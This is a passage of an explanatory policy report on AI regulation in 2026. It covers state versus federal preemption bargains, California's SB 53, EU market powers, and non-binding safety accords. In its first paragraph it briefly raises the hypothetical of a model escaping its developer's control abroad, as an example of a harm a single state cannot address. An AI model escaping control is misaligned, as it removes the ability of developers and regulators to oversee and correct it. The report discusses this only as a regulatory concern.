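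A single jurisdiction can also do much more about some harms than others. California can protect warehouse workers from emotion-reading cameras even if no other state does, but not from a model that escapes its developer's control in another country. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe, but a company could keep a dangerous model for its own use and never market it there. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron suggested making market access conditional on agreement with the Paris Call's principles. That would give companies a strong commercial reason to sign, but it wouldn't address models they keep for their own use.

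Bargaining can set one aim against another. The June draft offered federal audits in exchange for a freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. Trahan's office said the freeze would cover a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. People concerned about privacy would have given up some transparency so that people worried about catastrophe could get auditors. On 19 November Trahan proposed a different bargain, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Federal rules would become a minimum, and states could keep more protective laws. This removes most of the conflict between the two causes, but also much of what the industry wanted. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without Republican support.

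### Whether 2026 brought a real shift towards control

Binding law did shift, but modestly. SB 53 took effect in January, and the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models in August. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws on safety plans and incident reports, including one in Illinois that requires safety audits. Most of these laws require companies to disclose what they are doing but let them decide what level of safety is sufficient. The main exception is Europe's power to withdraw a model from the market, which applies only after a developer has built the model.

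The more ambitious measures of the autumn, the White House accord, the Paris Call and the UN appeal, all concentrate on safety and control, but they are promises or proposals that a company could ignore without paying a fine. They are evidence that priorities are changing, because a president who had called fears about AI a hoax later signed a document that included outside audits, but they are weak evidence that anyone is safer. California, at least, did not abandon other concerns to make room for safety and control. Its new employment laws are more binding than anything the companies signed in Washington or Paris.

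Some of the promises could become legally enforceable indirectly. SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, but the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. If a company added the accord's promise to hire an outside auditor to its published framework and then failed to hire one, California could sue it. The first frameworks published after the 31 December deadline will show which companies are willing to take that risk.
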